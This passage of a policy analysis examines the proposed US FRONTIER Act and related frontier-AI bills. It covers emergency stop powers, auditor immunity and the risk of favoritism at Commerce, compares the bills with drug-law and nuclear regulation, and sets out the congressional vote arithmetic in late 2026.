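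Nobody in these procedures represents the people an attacker might hurt. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer contest an order, but it gives a water utility or a patients' group no hearing if the secretary decides not to issue an order. Victims would also struggle to sue a licensed auditor who had approved a dangerous developer's safeguards, because the bill makes such auditors immune except for wilful misconduct. The immunity may persuade more firms to do the work, but it also gives auditors less reason to be careful.

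The Commerce Department is an awkward choice to hold the power to stop a release, because it also promotes American business. The bill would create a new under secretary for AI security to advise the secretary, who could ignore the advice. A president who wanted to spare a friendly company or punish a hostile one would need only the secretary's help. Anthropic's draft addresses the risk of punishment by requiring Commerce to go to a judge, but it doesn't address the risk of favoritism, because the judge can act only if Commerce asks.

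### What the drafters borrowed

Drug law already has an emergency power much like the FRONTIER Act's. The US health secretary can suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health", and the maker then gets a quick hearing. Secretaries have hardly ever used this power. The best-known case is from 1977, when the secretary suspended approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that was causing an often fatal blood disorder.

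| Element | Where it appears | Regime it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing before sale | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill; Amodei's outline | Drug approval |
| Emergency stop, then a hearing or court review | FRONTIER Act; California's recommendations | Drug law's imminent-hazard power; quarantine |
| Rapid incident reports | EU AI Act; FRONTIER Act; state laws | Public health; infrastructure law |
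| Outside examiners with continuing access | FRONTIER Act; Amodei's outline | Arms-control inspection; supervision of banks and nuclear plants |
| Licences for foreign users | June letter | Non-proliferation |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, observes that the FRONTIER Act borrows more of the reporting than of the power to act. It notes that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve no harm, and that the deadline is 72 hours instead of the 15 days in an earlier draft. The government would learn about many small dangers but could order a stop only for very large ones. That is sensible up to a point, since a health department also hears of far more illnesses than lead to quarantine. But health officials can do many things short of quarantine, whereas the bill gives the secretary no emergency power over a model that might kill 20 people.

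*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes sorting models into hazard levels, as the government already does with nuclear facilities and with laboratories that handle germs. Each level would have its own required safeguards, and examiners would work inside the companies. A regulator could then demand stronger protection for a moderately dangerous model without blocking its release. The plan would still need tests accurate enough to tell one level from the next.

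### The bills in early December

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that no comprehensive federal AI law was in force on 2 December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

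Trahan was already rewriting her proposal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't accepted the changes. Her new outline would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one and override only weaker ones. She hadn't released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Technology companies had wanted a single national rule, so the change removes one of their main reasons to support the bill.

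The Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin thinks reporting duties and kill switches might attract that many Republicans, but he expects it to be much harder to win them over to a strong AI safety law.
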